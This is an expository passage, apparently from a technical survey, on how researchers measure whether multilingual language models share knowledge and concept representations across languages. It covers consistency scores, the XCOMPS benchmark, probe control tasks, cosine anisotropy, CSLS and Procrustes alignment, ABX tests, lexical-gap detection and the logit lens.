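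A model might also understand the sentences but misunderstand what it should do with them. To distinguish this from misunderstanding the sentences, Ohmer and colleagues translated only the instruction or only the material it applied to. On XNLI, agreement with the all-English version was 57.9% when only the instruction was in German and 88.5% when only the sentences were. Most of the German disagreement on this task therefore came from the instruction, which is long and asks for one of three technical labels. The 51.2% in the table thus doesn't show that GPT-3.5 represented the content of the sentences differently in German. Reading comprehension has a simpler instruction and showed the opposite pattern, with 94.1% agreement when only the instruction was in German and 84.7% when only the passage and questions were.

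They also found direct evidence that some knowledge was tied to a language. GPT-3.5 tended to do better on questions about a country's writers and companies when asked in that country's language. Its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost 4 points higher in Dutch than its average across all languages. The effect is small but statistically significant, and a model that stored each fact once for all languages should not show it.

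### Reading agreement and disagreement

A model that gives Friedrich Schiller's year of birth as 1759 in both English and German may have learned the date separately from English and German texts. Famous facts appear in more languages than obscure ones, so a model that stored its knowledge separately for each language would still tend to answer the same questions correctly in both. Even if its answers agree more often than independent guessing would produce, that doesn't prove the model uses shared knowledge for both languages.

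Ohmer and colleagues argue that agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence than agreement on a right one, because a model is unlikely to have learned the same error twice. GPT-3.5's answers matched across languages less often when its English answer was wrong, and they conclude that it had learned many of its right answers separately in each language. The argument works best for open questions. Each PAWS or COPA question has only two options, so wrong answers in two languages always match. Even for open questions, errors can spread between languages when people translate web pages, and a model can then learn the same misconception separately in each language.

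Experiments that control the training data give a clearer answer. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers removed all Persian text about certain entities from a model's further training data, so the model could know the facts in Persian only by transferring them from English. Its transfer score was 39.9%, compared with a floor of 26.0% for a model without the knowledge, which means that some of the knowledge transferred but most did not.

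Answers in different languages can also match by chance, especially when there are few options. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested eight models on yes-or-no questions from Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Grok and Qwen each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of the votes. But Grok said yes to only 6% to 17% of the proposals, depending on the language. Independent answers at those rates would match in all four languages about 61% of the time, mostly because all four would be no. Qwen said yes about half the time, which would produce a match by chance only about 12% of the time, so its 83.3% is much stronger evidence of a stable position. In a study of agents that use software tools, *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) measured the chance level and found that it largely explained the ranking of the smaller models.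 It also found that agents can reach the same answer in two languages by measurably different routes.

A score that leaves out shared errors avoids some of these problems. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses *directional consistency*:

1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English)

This score is the share of claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in the other language. It gives no credit for claims the model gets wrong in both, so it doesn't measure shared errors, which are the most informative cases if Ohmer and colleagues are right.

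Disagreement also has several possible causes. Sometimes different answers are correct, as with emergency phone numbers, which vary by country. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that most multilingual medical benchmarks count every difference from the original answer as an error, even though some differences may reflect the place where the question is asked. In other cases, the model has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it when asked. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) had models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o identify which language a fact was likely to come from, reason in a language of their choice, and answer in the language of the question. This raised accuracy by 16 points on general facts and 15 points on facts tied to one language, compared with 7 and 6 points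 when the models reasoned in the language of the question. A wrong answer in Japanese is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact or the concepts needed to state it.

### Results for newer models

GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, and some of the results have changed. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, on three benchmarks. It describes transfer between languages as nearly solved on two of them, which cover mathematics and academic knowledge and reasoning. The third, ECLeKTic, is much harder and tests knowledge of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. When the questions were in a different language from the article, the open model GPT-OSS-120B answered 25.4% of them correctly.

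They also show that common measures of transfer can mislead. Accuracy in the target languages rises almost in a straight line with accuracy in the source language, so a model that simply knows more will seem to transfer more. To correct for this, they ask each question ten times in each language and fit a line through the origin:

t = m × s

Here s is the share of attempts a model gets right on a question in the source language, t is the average share in the target languages, and the slope m is the score. A model with m = 1 does equally well in the source and target languages. GPT-OSS-120B scored 25.4% in the target languages and GPT-OSS-20B scored 18.0%, but both had a slope of about 0.82. The larger model answered more questions correctly, but about the same proportion of that performance carried over to the target languages. Bajpai and colleagues did find clear progress over time, and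 slower progress with model size.

Other results also suggest that facts are the harder case. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) put the same trivia questions to 30 models in six languages and found noticeable differences between languages even in several models with more than 20 billion parameters. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled repeated answers from four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick, and found that the distribution of answers changed with the language. On the Swiss votes, by contrast, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time and Claude 93.8%, compared with 50.0% for Mistral. These are opinion questions, and the prompt describes the proposal, so a model does not have to recall an obscure fact.

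Consistency tests become less informative as accuracy rises. A model that is right 95% of the time in both languages must answer consistently at least 90% of the time, however it stores its knowledge. Ohmer and colleagues acknowledge that their test mainly provides negative evidence.

### XCOMPS: the same properties in 17 languages

Questions about medallists and company headquarters test knowledge of particular people and places. A test of concepts should ask about things like toasters. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2023), in *COMPS*, wrote pairs of English sentences that differ in one concept, where only one of the two concepts has the stated property. He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *XCOMPS*, extended this to 17 other languages with the same 521 concepts, for a total of about 244,300 pairs. For the true sentence "A toaster is used for heating food", the wrong concept can be one of four types:

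| Type | How the wrong concept relates to the right one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | Belongs to the same category | coffee maker |
| Overlap | Shares other properties | refrigerator |
| Co-occurrence | Often appears in similar contexts | kettle |
| Random | Any concept without the property | wren |

Some of these labels are debatable, since people do heat soup in kettles. A model that gives an uncertain answer for such a pair may still understand both concepts.

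Experts first translated the concepts and properties into German and Chinese. GPT-4o then used the English, German and Chinese versions to translate them into the remaining 15 languages. The extra languages helped with ambiguous words. English "bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but German "Schläger" and Chinese 球拍 don't mean the animal. Speakers of each language corrected the results, and GPT-4o combined the concepts and properties into sentences.

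He and colleagues scored the models in three ways:

- **Prompted choice.** A question in the language being tested asks which of two concepts is more likely to have a property. The model is right if it gives the correct word a higher probability as the answer.
- **Sentence probability.** The model is right if it gives the true sentence a higher probability than the false one. No question is necessary, but the score also depends on how common the two words are.
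- **Probe.** A classifier learns to tell true sentences from false ones using the representation at the last token. He and colleagues train one for each layer and report the best.

The models scored high mainly when the wrong concept was random, and their scores dropped when it was similar to the right one. They also did better in English than in languages with less training data, and did especially badly in Hungarian and Catalan.

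Scores also fell as word structure became more complex. They were highest for languages such as Chinese, where words rarely change form, and lowest for agglutinative languages such as Hungarian and Turkish, which build words from many endings. He and colleagues suggest that this complexity makes concepts harder for a model to capture. But the comparison rests on two languages of the first kind and four agglutinative ones, which also differ in script and amount of training data. The paper's Hungarian example, "Kenyérpirító ételek melegítésére használják", also contains a grammatical error. The word for toaster lacks the ending "-t" that the verb requires, apparently because the concept was placed in front of the property unchanged. If such errors are common, the lower scores in languages with many endings could partly reflect bad grammar in the test.

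The first preprint of XCOMPS compared three variants of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, the Instruct version trained to follow instructions, and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that larger model's output). Instruction training raised the scores for prompted choice but hardly changed sentence probabilities or probe scores. In the base and Instruct models, probe scores dipped in the early layers, peaked around layers 12 to 16 of 32, and then declined gently. In the distilled model, they rose more steadily, without this peak. Its probe scores were 12 to 14 points higher than the base model's in low-resource languages such as Hungarian and Catalan when the wrong concept was similar to the right one, but slightly lower in English and for random wrong concepts.

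He and colleagues attributed the gain to distillation, which they said compresses the larger model's knowledge and so stabilises its concepts across languages. However, the distilled model has as many parameters as the base model, so compressing parameters can't explain the difference between them. In the version they published in August 2025, He and colleagues tested only the Instruct model and dropped the claims about distillation and instruction training. The 12 to 14 points are best treated as an unconfirmed result from one model.

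XCOMPS also doesn't measure consistency in Ohmer and colleagues' sense. It reports a score for each language, and a model could get the same score in two languages but get different pairs wrong. Because the pairs are translated across languages, researchers could use the same data to calculate how often a model makes the same choice in Spanish and in Korean.

### Probes and control tasks

Training a *probe* leaves the model itself unchanged. The probe in XCOMPS is a logistic regression, which calculates

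P(true sentence) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the representation of the sentence's last token at some layer, and the probe learns the weights w and the number b from labelled examples. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the representation contains information that separates true sentences from false ones. But the probe may be using a different property that correlates with the labels in its training data.

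Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They worked with probes that predict a word's part of speech. A probe could do well on this task just by recognising each word and memorising its usual label, such as "verb" for "walk". To measure how well a probe can memorise, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. No representation contains the random labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

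selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe trained on representations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have memorised almost everything. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first makes it easier to recognise individual words.

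Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one label, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. The objection is reasonable if selectivity is used to measure linguistic knowledge, but it matters less if the aim is only to find out whether memorisation could explain a result.

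A good control can be solved with the same shortcut as the real task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, a probe could have done well by detecting a representation's position in the chain of reasoning, so the researchers assigned the control's random labels by position.

In XCOMPS, the likely shortcut is the identity of the concept. There are roughly 3,600 pairs for each language and type of wrong concept, so each of the 521 concepts is the right one in about seven pairs. The paper mentions five folds for training and testing the probe but no separation by concept. If the folds were random, nearly every concept in a test fold also appeared in the training folds. A probe that has learned that sentences about toasters are usually true could label a new toaster sentence correctly without using the property. How much this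 would help depends on how unevenly each concept's sentences are split between true and false.

In an earlier study of English, Chinese and German, He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, did include a control. They replaced each sentence's representation with a fixed random vector, trained the probe on those, and lowered its real score if it did better than 0.5:

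corrected score = F × (1 + (0.5 − F_random) / 0.5)

F and F_random are the probe's scores on real and random vectors. For example, a score of 0.90 with a random score of 0.60 becomes 0.72. But two different sentences about toasters get unrelated random vectors, so the correction detects only repeated sentences and would miss a probe that recognises concepts. XCOMPS does not mention even this control. Researchers could remove the shortcut by putting all sentences about a concept into the same fold. They could also run a control task in which each concept has a random label.

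### Do probes show competence and prompts performance?

Linguists distinguish *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, how the speaker uses it. Someone who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the grammar. In both studies, He and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. They treat prompted choice as a measure of performance, probes as a measure of competence, and sentence probability as something in between. In the 2024 study, which used six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, probes scored 97% on syntax, while prompts scored 56.1%. They conclude that the models have far more competence than their answers to prompts show.

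The distinction is useful, and a prompt can fail to bring out what a model knows. But the two scores are not directly comparable. The probe learns from thousands of labelled sentences, while the prompt contains no solved examples. XCOMPS also uses the probe's best score from any layer, which gives the probe many chances to score well by luck. The 2024 study is fairer in this respect because it uses the last layer.

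The scores also measure different things. A prompt's score is its accuracy at choosing between two concepts, so guessing gives 50%. The probe's score is an F1, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of sentences labelled true that are true, and recall is the share of true sentences that the probe finds. On a set with equal numbers of true and false sentences, a probe that labels every sentence true has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1, calculated for the true sentences, is 0.67, although it has learned nothing. The probe is at a disadvantage in one respect, because it has to classify each sentence on its own, while the other two methods compare the sentences in a pair.

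Changes within a single measure are easier to interpret. In the preprint, instruction training raised the prompt scores and left the probe scores almost unchanged, as one would expect if it taught the model to answer questions rather than new facts about concepts such as toasters. But the probe scores would also have stayed the same if the probe relied on recognising concepts. In the base and Instruct models, sentence probabilities correlated strongly with probe scores, so both measures were mostly poor in the same languages. This gives little reason to think the probe had found knowledge that the output lacked.

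To compare languages, *Fair Fact-Checking* takes the difference between the probe and the model's own judgement in each language and subtracts the same difference in English. If a probe beat the model's answers by 10 points in English and 25 in Turkish, only the extra 15 points would need an explanation specific to Turkish. The advantage a probe gets from its training should largely cancel out if it is about equal in both languages. Within a single language, a claim that a model has more knowledge than its answers show still requires a common scale for internal and external knowledge.

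Calling a probe's score competence also raises a more basic problem. Linguists use *competence* to mean knowledge that a speaker uses, and *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) accordingly defines it as an ability to use knowledge of word meanings in a task. A probe shows that a classifier can extract some information from a representation, even if the model never uses it.

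## Measuring whether translations are represented alike

A probe learns its task from examples, so some of what it finds may come from its own training. Researchers can avoid this by comparing a model's representations directly. They run the model on "book" and on "livre", take the list of numbers that represents each word at the same layer, and calculate how similar the two lists are. This tests the second of the four claims, that a word and its translation have similar representations.

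### Why a high cosine proves little

The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (Σᵢ uᵢ × vᵢ) / (|u| × |v|)

Here uᵢ is the i-th number in u, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine of 1.

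A cosine of 0.95 between "book" and "livre" may not show that a model represents them alike, because in many models almost any two words or sentences score that high. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) compared random pairs of sentences in XLM-R and found a mean cosine of 0.92 in the eighth of its 12 layers and 0.99 at the output. Models that predict the next token have the same problem. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 of them with up to 14 billion parameters and found mean cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random representations.

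The vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property researchers call *anisotropy*. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) points out that if random pairs of words have an average cosine of 0.99, two words with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average random pair.

A few of the numbers are often responsible. Because a cosine is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each number contributes to it. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that a small set of "rogue dimensions" dominates the cosine of any two tokens. In XLM-R's eighth layer, one of the 768 numbers accounts for 0.77 of the mean cosine of 0.92. This number is consistently large, so all sentences look alike.

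The simplest correction is to subtract the average for random pairs:

adjusted similarity = cos(u, v) − mean cosine of random pairs

This gives the scale a sensible zero, but it can't change which of two French words is nearer to "book", because it lowers both scores by the same amount. To change the ranking, researchers have to change the vectors. Hämmerl and colleagues tried this on a task that uses XLM-R's representations to find a sentence's translation among about 1,000 candidates. Averaged over 36 languages paired with English, the nearest candidate was the right one 50% of the time. This rose to 53% when they set the dominant number to zero, to 60% when they set 18 large ones to zero, and to 70% after *whitening*, which centres the vectors on zero, removes correlations between the dimensions and gives them equal variance.

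Guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, so even the unmodified vectors contained a lot of information about which sentences were translations, despite the mean cosine of 0.92. But anisotropy was only part of the problem. A version of XLM-R trained further on translated sentences scored 85% and benefited little from whitening. In plots of the original XLM-R's vectors, Arabic and English sentences formed almost separate clusters.

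Removing dominant directions can also do harm when the vectors are already well spread. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 models, mostly on English. In the nine with crowded vectors, removing the ten directions with the most variance raised the correlation between cosine and the reference labels from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions made little difference. In the ten models with well-spread vectors, removing the top directions slightly lowered the correlation because they carried useful information. Researchers should therefore check for crowding before they correct for it. After centring, the mean cosine of random pairs is not enough to check this, since *IsoScore* (2021) shows that centring brings it close to zero however unevenly the vectors are spread.

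### Comparing a translation with wrong answers

It is safer to ask whether "book" is closer to "livre" than to "fleur". If all vectors share a large common component, it raises both cosines, and the comparison depends on what is left. *Translation retrieval* extends this to a whole list of wrong answers. The usual score is precision at 1, the share of source words whose nearest neighbour in the other language is the right translation:

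P@1 = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[the nearest target vector to xᵢ is yᵢ]

Here xᵢ is the vector of the i-th source word and yᵢ is the vector of its translation. The score depends on the candidates, because "livre" is easier to find among a thousand random words than among "cahier", "page" and "journal". It also depends on the direction, because the French word closest to "book" may itself be closest to a different English word. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) therefore calculates the score in both directions.

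Retrieval has a weakness called *hubness*. Some vectors are near neighbours of a great many others, whatever they mean, so they keep turning up as wrong answers. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), the source of the dictionary-free matching of word embeddings that Ramidi and Scharp cite, introduced a correction called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS):

CSLS(x, y) = 2 × cos(x, y) − r_T(x) − r_S(y)

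Here r_T(x) is the mean cosine between the source word and its k nearest words in the target language, and r_S(y) is the mean cosine between the target word and its k nearest words in the source language. Researchers usually set k to 10.

Suppose "book" has a cosine of 0.80 with "chose" (thing) and 0.78 with "livre", so plain retrieval returns "chose". But "chose" is a hub, with a mean cosine of 0.79 to its ten nearest English words, compared with 0.60 for "livre". If r_T for "book" is 0.70, then "chose" scores 1.60 − 0.70 − 0.79 = 0.11 and "livre" scores 1.56 − 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.26, so "livre" is retrieved instead. The term r_T(x) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect this choice, but it matters when researchers compare scores between different source words.

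Translations could also fail to match because the two languages have the same layout in different parts of the space. *Procrustes analysis* looks for a rotation that brings them together. Let X be a table with one source word per row and Y a table with their translations in the same order. The best rotation W is the one that makes XW as close as possible to Y, and it has an exact solution:

W = U × Vᵀ, where U × Σ × Vᵀ is the singular value decomposition of Xᵀ × Y

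W can include a reflection as well as a rotation. Both leave all lengths and angles within a language unchanged, so W can't move "book" closer to "page" to improve the fit. If the mapped English words land near translations that were not used to fit W, the two languages share a layout.

Rotations need to be tested on new words because they can overfit, just as probes can. Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, fitted rotations between Korean and English emotion words. They used fewer than 190 word pairs in more than 256 dimensions, so a rotation could match almost any pairing. P@1 was about 99% on the pairs used for fitting and 16% to 18% on new ones. Without a rotation, P@1 on new pairs was about 42%, of which CSLS contributed about two points.

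More data may not be enough to fix this. *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) used 3,000 concepts for fitting, half of them abstract. Jung and colleagues report that rotation often made retrieval worse there too when the languages were very different.

For a single model, researchers should report results both with and without a rotation that aligns the languages. If a good score depends on the rotation, the languages have similar layouts, but "book" and "livre" are not necessarily in the same place. Comparing separately trained models always requires a mapping of this kind. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, found only weak correlations, between 0.05 and 0.15, after applying one.

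### The ABX test

The ABX test, which de Seyssel and colleagues adapted from speech research, controls the comparison more tightly. Each item consists of three sentences, and the model passes if X is closer to A than to B:

score(A, B, X) = 1 if cos(X, A) > cos(X, B), otherwise 0

The final score is the average over many triplets, and chance is 0.5. No training is necessary. The same formula gives a test of meaning or a test of language, depending on the choice of sentences:

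| | Meaning test | Language test |
|---|---|---|
| X | The weather is nice today. | The weather is nice today. |
| A | La météo est bonne aujourd'hui. | I need to buy groceries. |
| B | Je dois acheter des provisions. | Je dois acheter des provisions. |
| What A shares with X | Meaning | Language |
| What A shares with B | Language | Meaning |

In the meaning test, A and B are both French, so grouping sentences only by language would not place X nearer to either. In the language test, A and B both mean that the speaker needs groceries, so they differ only in language.

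A small invented model shows how the scoring works. Suppose each sentence has three numbers. The first is 10 for every sentence, as in a crowded space. The second is 1 for English and −1 for French, and the third is 2 for the weather and −2 for groceries. The meaning triplet is then:

- X = (10, 1, 2)
- A = (10, −1, 2)
- B = (10, −1, −2)

All three vectors have a squared length of 105. The cosine of X and A is (100 − 1 + 4) / 105 = 0.981, and the cosine of X and B is (100 − 1 − 4) / 105 = 0.905. X is closer to A, so the score is 1. B, the unrelated sentence, also has a cosine above 0.9 with X, which would seem high without the comparison to A.

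The model also passes the language test. In that test, A is the English sentence about groceries, (10, 1, −2), which has a cosine of 0.924 with X, while B's cosine is again 0.905. A model can therefore score well on both tests, because it can separate both languages and meanings.

Real sentences differ in many other ways, which can cause errors. If we add a fourth number for something incidental, such as the number of tokens, and set it to 3 for X and B but −3 for A, the cosine of X and A drops to 0.825, while that of X and B is 0.912. The model then fails the meaning test, although the number for meaning is unchanged. The size of the difference between the two cosines doesn't affect the score. If the number for language in the original example were 0.1 instead of 1, the language test would compare 0.9231 with 0.9229 and still award a full point. An ABX score therefore measures how reliably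 a difference shows up against everything else that varies, not how far apart the two groups are.

### Results for XLM-R

De Seyssel and colleagues used 36 languages, which form 630 pairs, and about 100,000 triplets per pair for each test. The sentences came from a collection of professional-style test texts translated into 55 languages. They represented each sentence by the average of its token representations. To follow training, they used copies of XLM-R that another team had saved while retraining the model from scratch. As a check, they built triplets in which all three sentences shared the property being tested, and the scores were close to the expected 0.5.

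Averaged over layers and language pairs, both scores were above chance at every stage of training. The meaning score rose steadily, while the language score dropped early and later recovered somewhat. In the finished model, the language score fell and the meaning score rose from the lower layers to the upper ones. This trend partly reversed in the last layer, where the language score rose and the meaning score dropped slightly. This pattern fits a model that starts from the words of one language, builds a more language-agnostic representation, and returns to a particular language when it has to fill in a word.

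Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, found a similar pattern in next-token prediction models with 180 million and 572 million parameters. The models' meaning scores peaked in the middle layers, and their language scores were highest in the first and last layers.

Language pairs with high meaning ABX scores also tended to have good translation retrieval, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.73 when both measures used only the last layer, and 0.53 when de Seyssel and colleagues compared retrieval in the last layer with ABX scores from all layers. This supports the test, although both measures could share the same errors. A translation often keeps the names and numbers of the original, so X and A may both contain "Paris" or "2024" while a randomly chosen B contains neither. The meaning test controls for the language of A and B, but not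 for shared spelling.

A random B is also an easy wrong answer. To pass the example as XLM-R did, a model only has to separate weather from shopping. A version for concepts could use "book" as X, "livre" as A and "journal" (newspaper) as B, with words from a list that excludes shared spellings. This would combine the ABX design with XCOMPS's use of wrong answers that are similar to the right one.

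Language pairs with high language scores tended to have low meaning scores. The rank correlation was −0.83 in the finished model, and almost no pair scored high on both. De Seyssel and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off. The method does not force one, since the invented model passes both tests. However, differences in how closely the languages are related could produce much of the correlation, which would be a simpler explanation than competition inside the model. Danish and Swedish share many words and constructions, which makes their sentences harder to tell apart and their translations easier to match. The reverse is true of pairs such as Danish and Korean. The correlation across layers was weaker, at −0.66, and several middle layers did moderately well on both tests.

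### Whether the scores predict performance

If the meaning score captured meaning that XLM-R can use, languages with higher scores should do better on tasks that depend on meaning. The obvious candidate is natural language inference, in which a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. De Seyssel and colleagues trained classifiers on XLM-R's representations for three tasks and fitted the equation

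accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × language score + β₂ × meaning score + error

The meaning score did not significantly predict performance on inference, part-of-speech tagging or name recognition, either within languages or when a classifier trained in one language was tested in another. Languages with higher language scores, which XLM-R separated more clearly from the rest, had lower accuracy in part-of-speech tagging. Language pairs with higher scores also showed less transfer in tagging and name recognition.

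The inference result is evidence against treating the meaning score as a general measure of understanding, but it is weaker evidence that the score has no connection to inference. Only 13 languages had inference data, and the two scores are strongly correlated, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a regression. The tasks also differ. "The weather is nice" and "The weather is not nice" share a topic and most of their words, so a representation could place both far from a sentence about groceries and still miss the contradiction. De Seyssel and colleagues add that flaws in the inference data let models guess some answers from the second sentence alone.

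The negative effect of the language score doesn't mean that separating languages is harmful. In *Language Discrimination Improves Linguistic Learning in Multilingual Speech Models*, de Seyssel, Chi and Aldeneh (2026) gave a small English–French speech model extra training to distinguish the two languages. Its error on the language ABX test fell from 27.0% to 5.2%, and its score on a vocabulary test rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, though with considerable variation between training runs. Sounds from the two languages remained mixed in the model's representations. Even before the extra training, a linear probe could identify the language with less than 1% error, so a poor ABX score doesn't show that the information is absent.

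Other measures predict performance better, but they test something different. Holmström and colleagues measured how well their 21 models transferred what they learned in English to other languages on five tasks, including inference, and compared the results with four measures of sharing. One of these, interlingual local overlap, finds the five nearest neighbours of each token and measures how often they come from other languages. It had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer. CKA, a common measure that compares the overall similarity structure of two sets of representations, had a correlation of only 0.14.

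Local overlap was the only measure still linked with transfer after controls for model size, model family and task. But it doesn't measure whether the neighbours are translations, so a token of "book" surrounded by French words for flowers would count as shared. The comparison is also between whole models from only five families, and Holmström and colleagues warn that more varied training data could improve both overlap and transfer without one causing the other.

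### Words that have no translation

A good measure of shared meaning should give lower scores where a meaning isn't shared, as with lexical gaps like English "lovesick", which has no single-word equivalent in Korean. Jung and colleagues tested whether such words have weaker neighbours in the other language than words with a translation do.

They used adjectives for emotions because languages vary a lot in their words for emotions and people disagree about how to classify them. An existing hand-made word list identified 19 Korean and 27 English adjectives as gaps. For comparison, they used 209 Korean and 235 English adjectives that have a translation. They put each word into the sentence "I am X" or its Korean counterpart, ran the sentence through small models trained on Korean and English, and averaged the representations of the word's tokens.

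Next, they kept the ten combinations of model and layer, out of 19, that best separated correct translations from mismatched pairs. They combined each of these with four treatments of the vectors (with or without a Procrustes rotation, and with or without a reduction to 256 dimensions) and with 100 random divisions of the words. This produced 4,000 embedding spaces for each source language. In each space, they calculated the CSLS score between every source word and its nearest neighbour in the other language.

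They summarised each space by the area under the curve (AUC), which has a simple interpretation here:

AUC = P(a random gap word has a lower score than a random non-gap word)

Ignoring ties, an AUC of 0.5 means no difference, and an AUC of 1 means that every gap word scores lower than every non-gap word. The AUC was above 0.5 in 94% of the spaces for Korean words and 97% for English words.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. A space with an AUC of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.90. The 4,000 spaces are also not independent tests, because they all contain the same 19 or 27 gap words. If a few of these words were unusual for some other reason, they could shift the results in most of the spaces in the same direction.

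The classifiers show the size of the effect better. Jung and colleagues combined each word's scores from 20 configurations without a rotation and trained a logistic regression to estimate the probability that the word was a gap, leaving out one word at a time for testing. The AUC was 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifiers found 18 of the 19 Korean gaps and 26 of the 27 English ones.

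They also flagged many ordinary words. Jung and colleagues describe the precision as moderate and recommend using the method to draw up a shortlist for bilingual experts to check. Because gaps are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct finds. If a classifier wrongly flagged 20% of the 209 ordinary Korean words, it would produce about 42 false alarms alongside 18 correct finds.

The classifiers missed two gaps. One is the Korean 기고만장하다, which can mean either to be enraged or to be in one's glory, and only one of these meanings lacks an English word. The other is "lovesick", which they may have missed because averaging the representations of its pieces gives something close to "love" and "sick", which both have Korean equivalents.

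The AUCs are imprecise because there are so few gap words. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.69 to 0.93 for Korean and 0.65 to 0.87 for English. Both exclude 0.5, so gap words probably do differ from other words in these models. But the intervals overlap too much to show which language's gaps are easier to find, and the data can't support conclusions about particular kinds of gap.

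The true uncertainty is larger, because Jung and colleagues used the same words to make several choices. They dropped the rotated spaces from the main classifiers after seeing that those spaces separated the gap words less well, and they chose the regression's penalty strength after comparing results. With other penalties, the Korean classifier found as few as 11 of the 19 gaps. A new list of gap words, perhaps from another domain or language pair, would be a much better test than more embedding spaces.

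Even so, the result fits the idea that these models represent more than a dictionary of word pairs. A model that had only matched each Korean word with the closest available English one could have placed gap words, which have no real English equivalent, as near to their English neighbours as other words. Instead, gap words seem to be farther from their neighbours. Untranslatability would then show up as a matter of degree, which suits emotion words better than a yes-or-no label does.

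Gap words might have weak neighbours for other reasons. The researchers did not match them with ordinary words for frequency or number of tokens, and being rare or heavily split might be enough to weaken a word's neighbours. Ordinary words had a P@1 of about 42%, which means their nearest neighbour was wrong more often than not, so their higher scores can't come only from finding the right translation. A weak neighbour also doesn't show how well the model represents the gap word itself. The model may precisely represent a Korean emotion that takes a whole phrase to describe in English.

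### Similarity and use

Two representations can have a high cosine and still affect the model's output differently, because cosine and the model's later layers weigh the numbers differently. Large numbers affect cosine most, but a later layer multiplies each number by weights learned during training, so a small number can have a large effect. In the invented triplet, the English and French sentences about the weather have a cosine of 0.981 and differ only in the number for language. A model continuing the text needs that number to choose between English and French words.

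Holmström and colleagues found something similar in real models. In many middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two directions contained 98% of the variance, and a probe limited to them could not identify the language. A probe on the remaining directions identified it with 96% to 99% accuracy. A measure based only on the largest differences would make these layers seem to treat all languages alike, although information about the language is still available to later layers.

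Models can also perform almost equally well when their similarity scores differ greatly. Glocker and colleagues trained two models of 572 million parameters on the same multilingual data, from different starting points. The models scored about the same on the tests of grammar and text prediction. But in one, the meaning score fell sharply around layers 12 and 13 and recovered only partly, while in the other it kept rising. If these tasks had required close agreement between translations in the middle layers, the model whose meaning score fell should have done worse. It may have used the representations in a way that cosine similarity doesn't capture, or the tasks may not have required shared meaning at all, and similarity scores alone can't show which.

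## Reading the middle layers as words

Similarity scores show that two representations are alike, but not what they contain. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, turns a middle layer's representation into words. Its results started a dispute about whether language models work in English internally, even when they read and write other languages.

### How the logit lens works

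A model normally applies its output step only after the last layer. But representations have the same length in every layer, so researchers can apply the same step earlier:

z = U · norm(h(n, j))

Here h(n, j) is the representation at the prompt's last position n after layer j, U is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output step. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities, which gives a prediction of the next token at every layer. The prediction at the last layer is the model's actual prediction.

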